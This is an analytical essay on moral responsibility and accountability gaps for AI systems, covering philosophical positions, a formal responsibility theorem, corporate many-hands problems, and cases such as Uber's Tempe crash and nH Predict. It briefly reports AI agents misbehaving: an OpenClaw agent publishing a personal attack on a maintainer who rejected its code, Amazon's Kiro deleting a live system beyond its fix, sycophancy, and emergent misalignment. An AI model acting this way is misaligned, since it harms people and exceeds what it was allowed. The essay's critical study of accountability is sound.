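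There are several kinds of dissent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents can count as moral agents at a suitable level of abstraction, where we describe what they do without asking whether they have feelings. Daniel Tigard argues that we can hold an AI system to account by sanctioning it and correcting its behaviour. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to the objection that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open the possibility that machines could one day feel pain. It uses a thought experiment, in which a scientist replaces a person's cells with microchips one at a time without changing how they work, to raise the question of whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot might feel something.

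Correcting a system's behaviour is useful, but it doesn't imply that the system is to blame. We correct a thermostat that is set too high, and hardly anyone would say that OpenAI punished GPT-4o by withdrawing its sycophantic version. Even if a future system could deserve blame, that wouldn't by itself clear the people who deployed it, just as a soldier's guilt doesn't clear the officer who gave him an unlawful order.

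Some of this disagreement continues a debate philosophers have had since Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", about whether being responsible or being held responsible comes first. On one view, a person must have certain capacities, such as control, before it is right to blame her. On the Strawsonian view, our practices of resenting, thanking and forgiving each other make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors on the responsibility gap by these views. Only those who started from capacities believed in the gap, presumably because practices can change to fit new technology.

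Tibebu and Shemtaga cite evidence that ordinary people often attribute moral agency to AI while denying that it is conscious. If our practices settle who is responsible, that might make the machines responsible. Oimann and Tollon discuss a similar problem about young children, who wouldn't become responsible even if most adults started to blame them. Philosophers who start from practices usually reply that the blame also has to be fitting. That is sensible, but they then have to explain what makes it fitting, which seems to bring capacities back into the discussion.

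### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI gives us too many responsible people instead of too few. He means that these people are answerable, not that they are to blame. Others can ask them to justify what they did and, in some cases, have a right to a reply. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not she was at fault.

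Kiener's main example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child although he was driving carefully and could not have foreseen the accident. But all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, and he did hit one. Kiener thinks that the child's parents can therefore demand an answer. It can be short. The driver might acknowledge his part in the accident, explain what precautions he took, and say that he did his best. If he instead told them that it had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them, and we could blame him for that.

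Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after the accident as a reason to answer to the parents. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. It also conflicts with the usual philosophical account, on which people answer only for things that reflect their judgment. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reveals nothing about how he weighs reasons.

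An autonomous lorry has no driver, but many people are involved in developing it. Engineers write the control software, testers simulate rare situations, compliance officers check it against safety standards, and interface designers decide how often it alerts the person on board. If these people helped to cause an accident and had obligations to guard against it, they are all answerable. It is harder to decide in practice what each of them owes the victim.

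Kiener's account works well for opaque systems because people can answer for a harm without being able to explain what happened inside the model. A hospital that missed a woman's cancer can tell her why it bought the scanner and how it checked the results. This fills the accountability gaps but not the culpability gap. Kiener says that the lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, and a careful engineer could presumably do the same. Answering could also become too easy. "We did our best" means less from a company whose lawyers have sent the same sentence to hundreds of families than from a distraught driver. An organisation's answer is worth more if an outsider can check it.

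(Kiener's answerability is a moral notion and differs from strict liability, which is a legal one.)

### Nobody fit to punish

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher John Danaher drew on psychological evidence that humans are innate retributivists who look for someone to punish when they suffer harm. If robots cause more of the harm, and no human or robot is an appropriate target for punishment, the result is what he calls a retribution gap. This gap can exist even if someone is responsible in a weaker sense. For example, the parents of a dead child may not be satisfied with an engineer who only owes them an explanation.

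Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from Danaher the worry that frustrated people may look for a scapegoat. Steven Kraaijeveld argues that our retributive intuitions are poor guides to who deserves blame, so we can't conclude that anything is morally missing when they go unsatisfied. Both could be right, because an unreasonable demand for punishment can still lead to an innocent technician being imprisoned. A court therefore has to take the demand seriously without giving in to it.

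Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that whoever makes them will fail somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally sick patients may make no mistake and still think for the rest of her life about the patient who went without it. If a machine made the choice, perhaps nobody would have to live with having made it.

That idea is attractive for ventilators, but somebody still has to write the machine's rule or decide that the choice will be random. That decision is easier to bear because it is about patients in general, and it is easier to discuss in public. The idea becomes dangerous when an organisation describes its ordinary decisions as tragic. An insurer that refuses surgery to save money isn't in the doctor's position, and its owners shouldn't get the same relief.

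*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a gap needn't be a moral disaster. We hold people responsible partly to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer who repairs the system may achieve that without anyone being punished. We also hold people responsible to affirm the victim's dignity, which we can do in other ways, such as a funeral. The point about prevention assumes that the programmer's employer wants to pay for the repair, but companies often need a reason to do that. A funeral is a way to recognise a death, but it isn't an acknowledgement that anyone wronged the victim, which her family may want.

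### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that under certain conditions a responsibility gap is mathematically unavoidable. They model a group of people and AI agents, with arrows that show whose output influences whom. Their theorem is about loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a model that recommends treatments, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model.

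They measure an AI agent's autonomy in several ways, and the theorem uses two of them. Executive autonomy is how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. Let L be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop.

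They then lay down four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome can bear any responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which she could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

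The theorem also needs three assumptions about the group. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what a human would want and a policy of its own. Everyone with some causal effect on an outcome must have some ability to foresee it, and vice versa. Influence must die down as it travels around the loop, so that the group settles into a stable pattern.

Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a limit on foresight from these assumptions. When only members of the loop can affect an outcome, no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − L. The shares of a loop's k members therefore add up to at most k × (1 − L). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when L is greater than 1 − 1/k. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

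For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If L is 0.8, each member can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 60%, and the other 40% belongs to nobody. Audits and oversight boards can't change this while L stays the same. Making the AI agents more transparent can help, but only because it lowers their epistemic autonomy and therefore L.

None of the paper's three original examples crosses the threshold. L is 0.175 for the hospital and 0.621 for a trading firm with eight AI agents. The third example, a set of AI tools for elected officials, has no loop. The trading firm crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy until L is 0.70, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also randomly generated 3,000 artificial groups, and the results matched the theorem. They acknowledge that this shows the model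 is consistent, not that it describes real organisations.

The theorem may not fit real organisations very well. It applies to outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, but a hospital has a manager who chose the models and can switch them off, so she has some effect on nearly everything that happens in the loop. The paper's proof that every mixed loop produces such outcomes seems to leave out people like her, because it assumes that an outsider's actions don't change what the members do. The assumption that influence dies down also excludes some of the most worrying cases, such as trading agents that set off a spiral of selling. Nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in a working company, and Tibebu and Shemtaga name doing so as the most useful next step.

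The foreseeability condition is an even bigger problem. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He could foresee the stranger's death with a probability of one in six. If the gun fires, the condition allows him at most a sixth of the responsibility and leaves the rest to nobody. That can't be right, and the gap appears even though no AI system is involved. The condition wrongly treats the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it, when a person who deliberately takes an unjustified risk can be fully responsible for the result. Similarly, if a hospital foresees a 3% chance of missing a woman's cancer and then misses it, its responsibility isn't limited to 3%.

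The revolver example also casts doubt on the paper's more reassuring claim that a proper division of responsibility is always possible below the threshold. The proof assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, but the gunman's add up to less.

The theorem allows AI agents to bear some of the responsibility. But if machines can't be responsible, the physician is the only one in the hospital's loop who can be, and she can bear at most 82.5% of it. So under the paper's own conditions, a gap appears long before the hospital reaches the Accountability Horizon.

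But responsibility need not be a fixed quantity that individuals divide among themselves. If two people plan a murder together, each is fully responsible for it. We can also hold the hospital accountable as an organisation. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. The theorem is therefore a useful warning against one way of dividing responsibility, but it doesn't prove that nobody would be answerable for a harm in a real company.

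### Which gaps survive

There is still a culpability gap, but it is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow thought. It exists when a system causes a kind of harm that careful people had no reason to expect, and it tends to close once the surprise becomes widely known, as with emergent misalignment. General-purpose systems may keep producing new surprises, though. A company that has seen several can expect another without knowing what it will be, so it has good reason to limit what the system can do and make sure that somebody can stop it. If the company has done both and an unfamiliar harm still occurs, it may deserve no blame.

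Part of the moral accountability gap remains. A doctor can always say why she relied on a model, how well it had performed and what she did to check it. But if the model is opaque, she can't say why it reached this diagnosis for this patient, and no theory of responsibility will explain that.

A gap in public accountability usually remains only because somebody who could close it has not. A government can publish the rules it applies and refuse to buy a system unless the supplier lets outsiders examine it.

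The active responsibility gap is probably the most common of the four gaps and the weakest excuse. Managers who never think about the harm their system might do still have a duty to prevent it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that unpredictability makes this duty more demanding, because developers who can't tell what a system will decide have to think harder than other engineers about what could go wrong.

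## Many hands: responsibility inside companies and supply chains

Managers with a duty to prevent harm rarely work alone, and each can often say truthfully that somebody else made the decision that mattered. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

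Thompson thought that the two usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, so a minister answers for a letter she never saw. Collective responsibility blames the whole group equally, so a clerk who objected is as guilty as the director who ignored him. Thompson preferred to look at each official's causal contribution and at how far she acted willingly. An official might dispute the first by saying "it would have happened without me" and the second by saying "nobody told me." Thompson asked when such excuses remove responsibility and when they only reduce it.

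This approach works fairly well for Robodebt. The official who intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared cannot use ignorance or lack of choice as an excuse. A clerk who posted the debt notices also contributed, but may have known little and had little choice.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through some faulty action. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with three co-authors, explains how machine learning changes each barrier.

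When many people help build a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels: nobody in a company is responsible for every decision about a program, separate groups of engineers write its parts, it depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and somebody else monitors it in use. They often start from a model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing a harm through all these contributions is a technical problem people can solve.

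The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes it hard to see that anyone was at fault. What counts as inevitable changes over time, since an error that was once unavoidable can become sloppy when a new debugging tool could catch it. Machine learning has given developers a stronger excuse, because a statistical model really will make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can avoid admitting carelessness by saying they expected the errors if it performs as promised, or by calling the problem a bug if it does much worse.

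Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Blaming chance can also hide the people responsible. Shuffling the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour-detection model works, so a developer might blame a missed tumour on randomness, even though they chose which version to release.

Nissenbaum called the last barrier "ownership without liability". Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of AI systems also use trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors.

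These barriers can be weakened. Many computer scientists blamed unfair discrimination on unbalanced training data and developed methods to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or as an unavoidable property of statistical models. This is encouraging, although companies don't have to use the fairer methods that researchers publish.

### A night-time phone line

Suppose a chain of clinics runs a telephone line at night. Software marks each call as urgent or not, based on the symptoms the caller describes. A nurse rings the urgent callers back within ten minutes and the others by morning. One night a 78-year-old man having a heart attack says he has "a bit of indigestion". The software marks his call as not urgent, and he dies before the nurse rings back.

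The software started with a data supplier, which sold recordings of calls to health lines that large employers run for their staff. A developer used them to train a model that scores how urgent a call is. An integrator, a company that builds other firms' components into a finished product, turned the model into the phone system and sold it to the clinics.

| | What they know | What they can change | Whom they can point to |
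|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Few of the recorded callers are over 65 | Which calls to collect, and how to describe them | The developer, who chose to buy them |
| Model developer | How often the model misses urgent calls in each age group | The training, the tests and the warnings to buyers | The supplier, for the data, and the integrator, for selling to clinics with older patients |
| Integrator | Which score counts as urgent | That cut-off, and what the nurse sees | The developer, for the scores, and the clinics, for accepting the cut-off |
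| Deployer (the clinics) | Who calls, and what happens to them | Whether to use the software, and which callers bypass it | The integrator, who said it was suitable |
| User (the nurse) | What a caller says when she rings back | The order of her calls, if she has time | The clinics, who told her to follow the list |

Suppose the model misses 2% of urgent calls from people under 65 and 12% of those from older people. Only 5% of urgent callers in the supplier's recordings are older, so the developer's tests show an average miss rate of 2.5% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12%). At the clinics, half of the urgent callers are older, so the software misses 7% of urgent calls (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12%).

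The developer's advertised figure of 2.5% is true, but the clinics get almost three times as many misses. The developer knows about the 12% but doesn't know who will be calling. The clinics do, but they have seen only the average. Either could have found the problem by asking the other a single question, and the integrator, who dealt with both, had the best opportunity to ask it.

Cooper and colleagues say that in cases like this it is hard to separate the maker's duty to state what a component is suitable for from the buyer's duty to check. That is true if we want to assign exact shares of blame, but all three companies neglected something simple, and one company's neglect doesn't excuse the others. An engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) expected AI developers to try that excuse anyway. He compared them to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined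 a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component".

The chain could also include researchers, if the developer chose its method because their paper described it as close to human performance. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, describe a presumption that answering for such claims is not part of a machine-learning researcher's job. The researchers who made the claim would have contributed only remotely to this death, but they could easily have said what they had not tested. The nurse could change the least, but is probably the only person in the chain the man's family will speak to.

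### Does the responsibility gap reduce to many hands?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is. *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), an earlier summary of the argument, considers three possibilities. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we understand a responsible group, such as a company. If it is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, or isn't a moral agent at all, we have to work out which of the many people who made and used it are responsible.

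Llorca Albareda accepts that AI adds some new elements. People now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria they use in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies were.

The argument fits the phone line well. If one woman had done the work of all five parties and had all their knowledge, she would have known that the model misses 12% of urgent calls from older people and that half of her urgent callers are older. If she had launched it anyway, she would clearly be culpable. There seems to be a gap in responsibility only because that knowledge is divided among several organisations.

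But suppose a lone developer in 2024 collects her own examples of flawed computer code, fine-tunes a model on them and releases it herself. The model starts to talk about taking over the world. She knows everything that anyone in her chain knows, yet she had no reason to expect emergent misalignment. There is also no group to hold responsible. So the argument covers many, probably most, real cases, but not this one.

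The developer used other people's tools and a model that somebody else had trained, so a defender could fairly reply that nobody works alone. But those people didn't expect the behaviour either, and adding more people who had no reason to foresee a harm doesn't make it a problem of many hands.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would call a developer working alone an "enabler", someone who makes a system's actions possible without directing them. If she tested the model for only an hour and gave it access to her customers' bank accounts, she may be indirectly to blame for what it does there, much as someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the later crash. If she took proper care, they would say that the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Even then she should withdraw the model, help anyone it harmed, and publish what happened so that other developers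 know about the risk. She may find this harder than a company would. Responsibility is harder to trace in a company because many people are involved, but a company also has more people who might notice a problem and more money to fix it.

### Can a company be to blame?

Llorca Albareda's other option, collective agency, has a longer history in debates about companies. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a company can be an agent in its own right because, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain, its procedures can produce decisions that none of its members directly supports.

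Suppose the clinics have three managers, who agree to launch the phone line only if the software is accurate, the nurses can cope with the urgent calls, and callers can easily ring again if they get worse. Anna doubts that the software is accurate, Ben doubts that the nurses can cope, and Chloe doubts that callers will get through a second time. All three therefore oppose the launch. But they vote on the conditions one at a time, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company launches the line anyway.

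Each manager voted honestly, so it is hard to say which of them is to blame. List and Pettit think that if we never blame the group itself, we will overlook some actions that somebody should answer for. Pettit also worries that people could avoid blame by organising a company so that it does wrong without any of them being at fault. The philosopher David Copp argues that if every member has an excuse, and it is implausible that nobody is to blame, then the company itself must be to blame.

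Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also treat companies as moral agents, but they reject this argument for it. They argue that sometimes nobody is to blame, and that in other cases we should look further and ask who set up the procedure. Here, whoever chaired the meeting could have asked at the end whether anyone actually wanted to launch. They also deny that Pettit's loophole exists, since people who deliberately build such an arrangement are indirectly to blame for its results. That is right in principle, but in practice somebody has to prove that the arrangement was deliberate, and a confusing company structure makes that harder.

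There are also practical reasons to hold the company responsible. It has more money than Anna, it can change how it votes, and it will probably still exist after she has left.

The main worry is that blaming the company shields the people in it. When the company pays, its shareholders or the taxpayers bear the cost, and the managers carry on as before. After Robodebt, the Australian government paid hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation, but the anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors. The political theorist Iris Marion Young saw a similar weakness in rules that make individuals liable. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) recounts her observation that people can plead ignorance, hide behind those they work for, or say that they were powerless. Agreeing that the employer is guilty makes it easier for people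 to hide behind it.

Young wanted to add a responsibility shared by everyone who contributes to or benefits from an unjust system. This could give a junior engineer a reason to speak up before anything goes wrong. It is less useful after a death, when it is open to Thompson's objection that spreading responsibility over a group treats very different people alike.

Blaming a company doesn't have to reduce the blame on its members. The clinics can owe the dead man's family compensation, and a manager at the developer can still be culpable for keeping quiet after seeing the 12% figure.

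### Are companies easier to control than models?

Large companies, like AI systems, can be opaque and hard to steer. Outsiders can't see why a company acted as it did, and a new chief executive may find that its conduct depends on old contracts, sales targets and habits that nobody fully understands. This complicates the people-first view that we should look past the machine to the people behind it.

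Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe autonomous machines and organisations as two kinds of artificial agent, because people make both, and both can act in ways that no individual decided on. Either can have a "control gap", which means it has less control over its actions than it should and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A self-driving car has one if nobody trained it for unexpected events. A company can have one if it has grown quickly but kept an outdated management structure, because information may never reach the person who needs it.

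If that is right, moving our concern from the model to "the people" may not lead us to anyone in control. It also means that it was optimistic to assume, in the replacement test, that conscientious owners could change how the insurer behaved. Real reformers often replace one or two people at the top, and the newcomers depend on the same staff and targets. Robodebt continued for years after government lawyers first raised doubts, which suggests that a warning to an organisation doesn't necessarily reach anyone willing to act on it.

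Organisations have officers, records and duties that others can enforce. A court can ask a manager under oath what she knew and compare her answer with her emails. Nobody can question a model this way, because its account of its own workings may be wrong even when no one is trying to mislead. The Robodebt inquiry established, years later, which warnings officials had received and what they did about them. Much of a company's opacity is concealment, in Burrell's sense, and a court can order the company to end it.

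The law can also give someone a duty before anything goes wrong. For example, it could require the clinics to name a person who compares missed calls by age every month and has the authority to switch off the software. This person wouldn't need to understand the whole company or the model.

This reply depends on people keeping honest records, someone being willing to enforce the duties, and the named person having real power. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene.

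Some safeguards work for both companies and machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a rule that keeps drones away from built-up areas with software that caps the financial risks an employee can take. Both limits reduce the danger without anyone having to understand the drone or the employee. But an employee who breaks the rule can explain herself and face consequences, whereas someone else has to do so for a drone. So companies may be as hard to steer as AI models, but they contain people who can answer for what they do.

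### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", and call this constitutive unaccountability. They analysed 15 academic papers, then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had collected for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a mixed social and technical one. From this material they derived 20 conditions that undermine accountability, in nine categories.

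They divide the problem of many hands into four of these conditions. Responsibility can spread within a company or between companies. It can keep spreading as AI agents start further agents or models train other models. Some firms are powerful enough to avoid rules that apply to everyone else. The conditions reinforce each other. For example, a longer supply chain makes a harm harder to trace and gives each company more opportunities to blame another.

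Two conditions came up only in the interviews. One was that an AI system can't be punished, which interviewees asserted without the legal or philosophical reasons that academics give. The other was that some people who build or run AI systems don't know about, or have no contact with, the standards that are supposed to apply to them. New standards won't help people who don't know about the existing ones. The researchers coded 20 interview passages about this lack of contact with standards and none in the papers.

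Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a prominent software library. After the code was rejected, the agent published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The companies and individuals behind such an agent form a chain of five layers. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

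That number sounds worse than it is, partly because any current AI system would get the same answer to several of the questions, such as whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, and they relied on three public sources. Their counts of interview passages don't show how common each condition is.

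"Regardless of effort" also covers only effort that leaves the existing arrangement in place. Nguyen and colleagues think new rules or different incentives could in principle deal with most of the conditions. They reserve the impossible end of their scale for cases such as expecting a machine to feel remorse. The maintainer of matplotlib only needed to know who was running the agent. He could have found out if operators had been required to register their agents and this operator had obeyed the rule.

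## Blaming the machine, and blaming the nearest person

For over a week, nobody could find the person running the agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer. The organisation behind an AI system is usually easy to find, but its managers can still avoid answering for a harm by blaming the software, which can't contradict them, or whichever employee was closest to it when it failed.

### Agency laundering

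In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham compare blaming the software to money laundering. A criminal mixes illegal cash with a shop's legitimate income to hide where it came from. Someone who launders agency mixes her own decision with a process that looks neutral, so that nobody asks for her reasons.

The first example, which doesn't involve a computer, is about the head of a university department who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do this alone, but then she would have to face the phlogiston scholars. So she hands the question to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

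On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It makes sure that something else, such as a committee or a program, has a causal role in that area.
3. It implies or says that this other thing is relevant, neutral, reliable or the like.
4. In doing so, it obscures the extent of its own causal role.
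5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for outcomes it is morally responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose the head also wants to abolish phlogiston studies, and knows any committee would vote to do so, but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. The first four conditions may still hold. But now she only has to explain why she set up a committee, and she can do that truthfully.

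A hospital that buys a scanner after sensible tests and then discovers that it misses cancers has made an honest error. It isn't laundering the decision if it tells patients what it knew and what it got wrong. Someone can also launder a good decision. Rubel and colleagues imagine a judge who thinks carefully about a sentence but writes only that he agrees with the defendant's risk score. The sentence may be fair, but the defendant can't find out the judge's reasons.

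The definition also distinguishes between two things Uber did to keep its drivers working. Its app reminded drivers when they were close to an earnings goal. This was pushy, but Uber was open about it, so Rubel and colleagues don't count it as laundering. The app also predicted when high demand would raise fares. Drivers who responded sometimes found the higher fares had disappeared, partly because so many other drivers had come too. Uber's chief executive said the market set the price, leaving out that Uber had designed the pricing and sent the prompts.

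A company can even launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap. Suppose a toy company sells a robot that learns its way around the house, without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler. The robot knocks one over, and the company says that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering because the claim draws attention away from the decision to sell a toy that wasn't fully tested. (Critics say the word "rogue" can have a similar effect, a dispute covered in the next section.) But a company that had tested the toy thoroughly could truthfully say the same thing, so the parents would have to see the test records to know which kind of company they were dealing with.

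### nH Predict

In 2023 the families of Medicare Advantage patients who had died filed a class action against the insurer UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), the families allege that the tool systematically denied necessary care that doctors had approved. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal.

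UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that nH Predict served only as a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. The case was still going on in April 2026, according to Killoran and Park, and the families had not proved their allegations.

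The complaint bases its alleged 90% figure on how often patients won when they challenged a denial, so the figure may not hold for denials in general. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 1% of them, and 90% of those appeals succeed. The insurer got at least 90 cases wrong, but we know very little about the 9,900 denials that nobody appealed, since people may mostly appeal their strongest cases. Still, a company that lost 90 out of 100 appeals would have an excellent reason to examine a sample of the unappealed denials.

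Was this agency laundering? An insurer is clearly responsible for its coverage decisions, and using a tool as a clinical guide implies that the tool is reliable. UnitedHealth disputes the second condition, that the tool had a causal role in the denials. But a guide can have a large causal role if the reviewer has two minutes per file, as at our invented insurer. To settle the question, a court would want to know how often reviewers departed from the tool's estimate and what happened to them when they did.

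UnitedHealth's defence also differs from what the theory of agency laundering would lead us to expect, because the company says that people, rather than the algorithm, made the decisions. If the families are right, the reviewers' signatures made the tool look less important than it was, which is closer to blaming the nearest person than to blaming the machine.

The most serious allegation is that the insurer knowingly used a tool that was wrong nine times out of ten. An insurer that did this would be culpable even if it disclosed it publicly, so the allegation is separate from any charge of laundering responsibility through the tool.

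### The person who takes the impact

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people near an automated system can end up protecting the technology instead. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

She discusses the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work normally and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, though the French investigators also described problems with training and with the feedback the pilots got from the plane's systems. Airbus knew these sensors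 could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from a simple scapegoat because the way the system is set up directs blame towards the operator. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then crashes, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned. Yet people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for hours. Engineers call this the handoff problem, and Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem.

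Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could tell only when patients said they were in pain. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

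*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It argues that when a company requires an employee to approve what an agent does, the company often gets both a legal defence and a person to blame. For the approval to mean anything, the employee needs to know why the agent proposes the action and whether anyone can reverse it. She also needs time to think and a technical way to refuse that the agent can't override.

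One of their examples is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. On their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. That goes too far, since someone could have narrowed the permissions beforehand. But they also report that Amazon had never extended its rule that two people must approve changes to cover AI agents, which was not that engineer's decision alone.

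### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a table of what the car's software was doing, at intervals as short as a tenth of a second. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and later switched between "bicycle" and "unknown object". Each time the label changed, the software stopped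 using its record of where she had been, so it treated her as standing still or as travelling along the next lane, and didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had built in the pause to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over. The software did not warn the driver when the pause began. If it could no longer avoid a crash by the end of the pause, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving.

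By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car, travelling at 44 miles per hour, needed about 40 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on its braking. By the same calculation, it was about 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her, but only about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. It hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for long periods during the trip, including most of the last six seconds. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. On either account she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB concluded an attentive driver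 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB also criticised decisions that Uber had made long before that night. The company had originally put two people in each test car and then removed one. It could check recordings of what its drivers were doing, but rarely did. It had no effective way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB described a long distraction like Vasquez's as a typical effect of such complacency.

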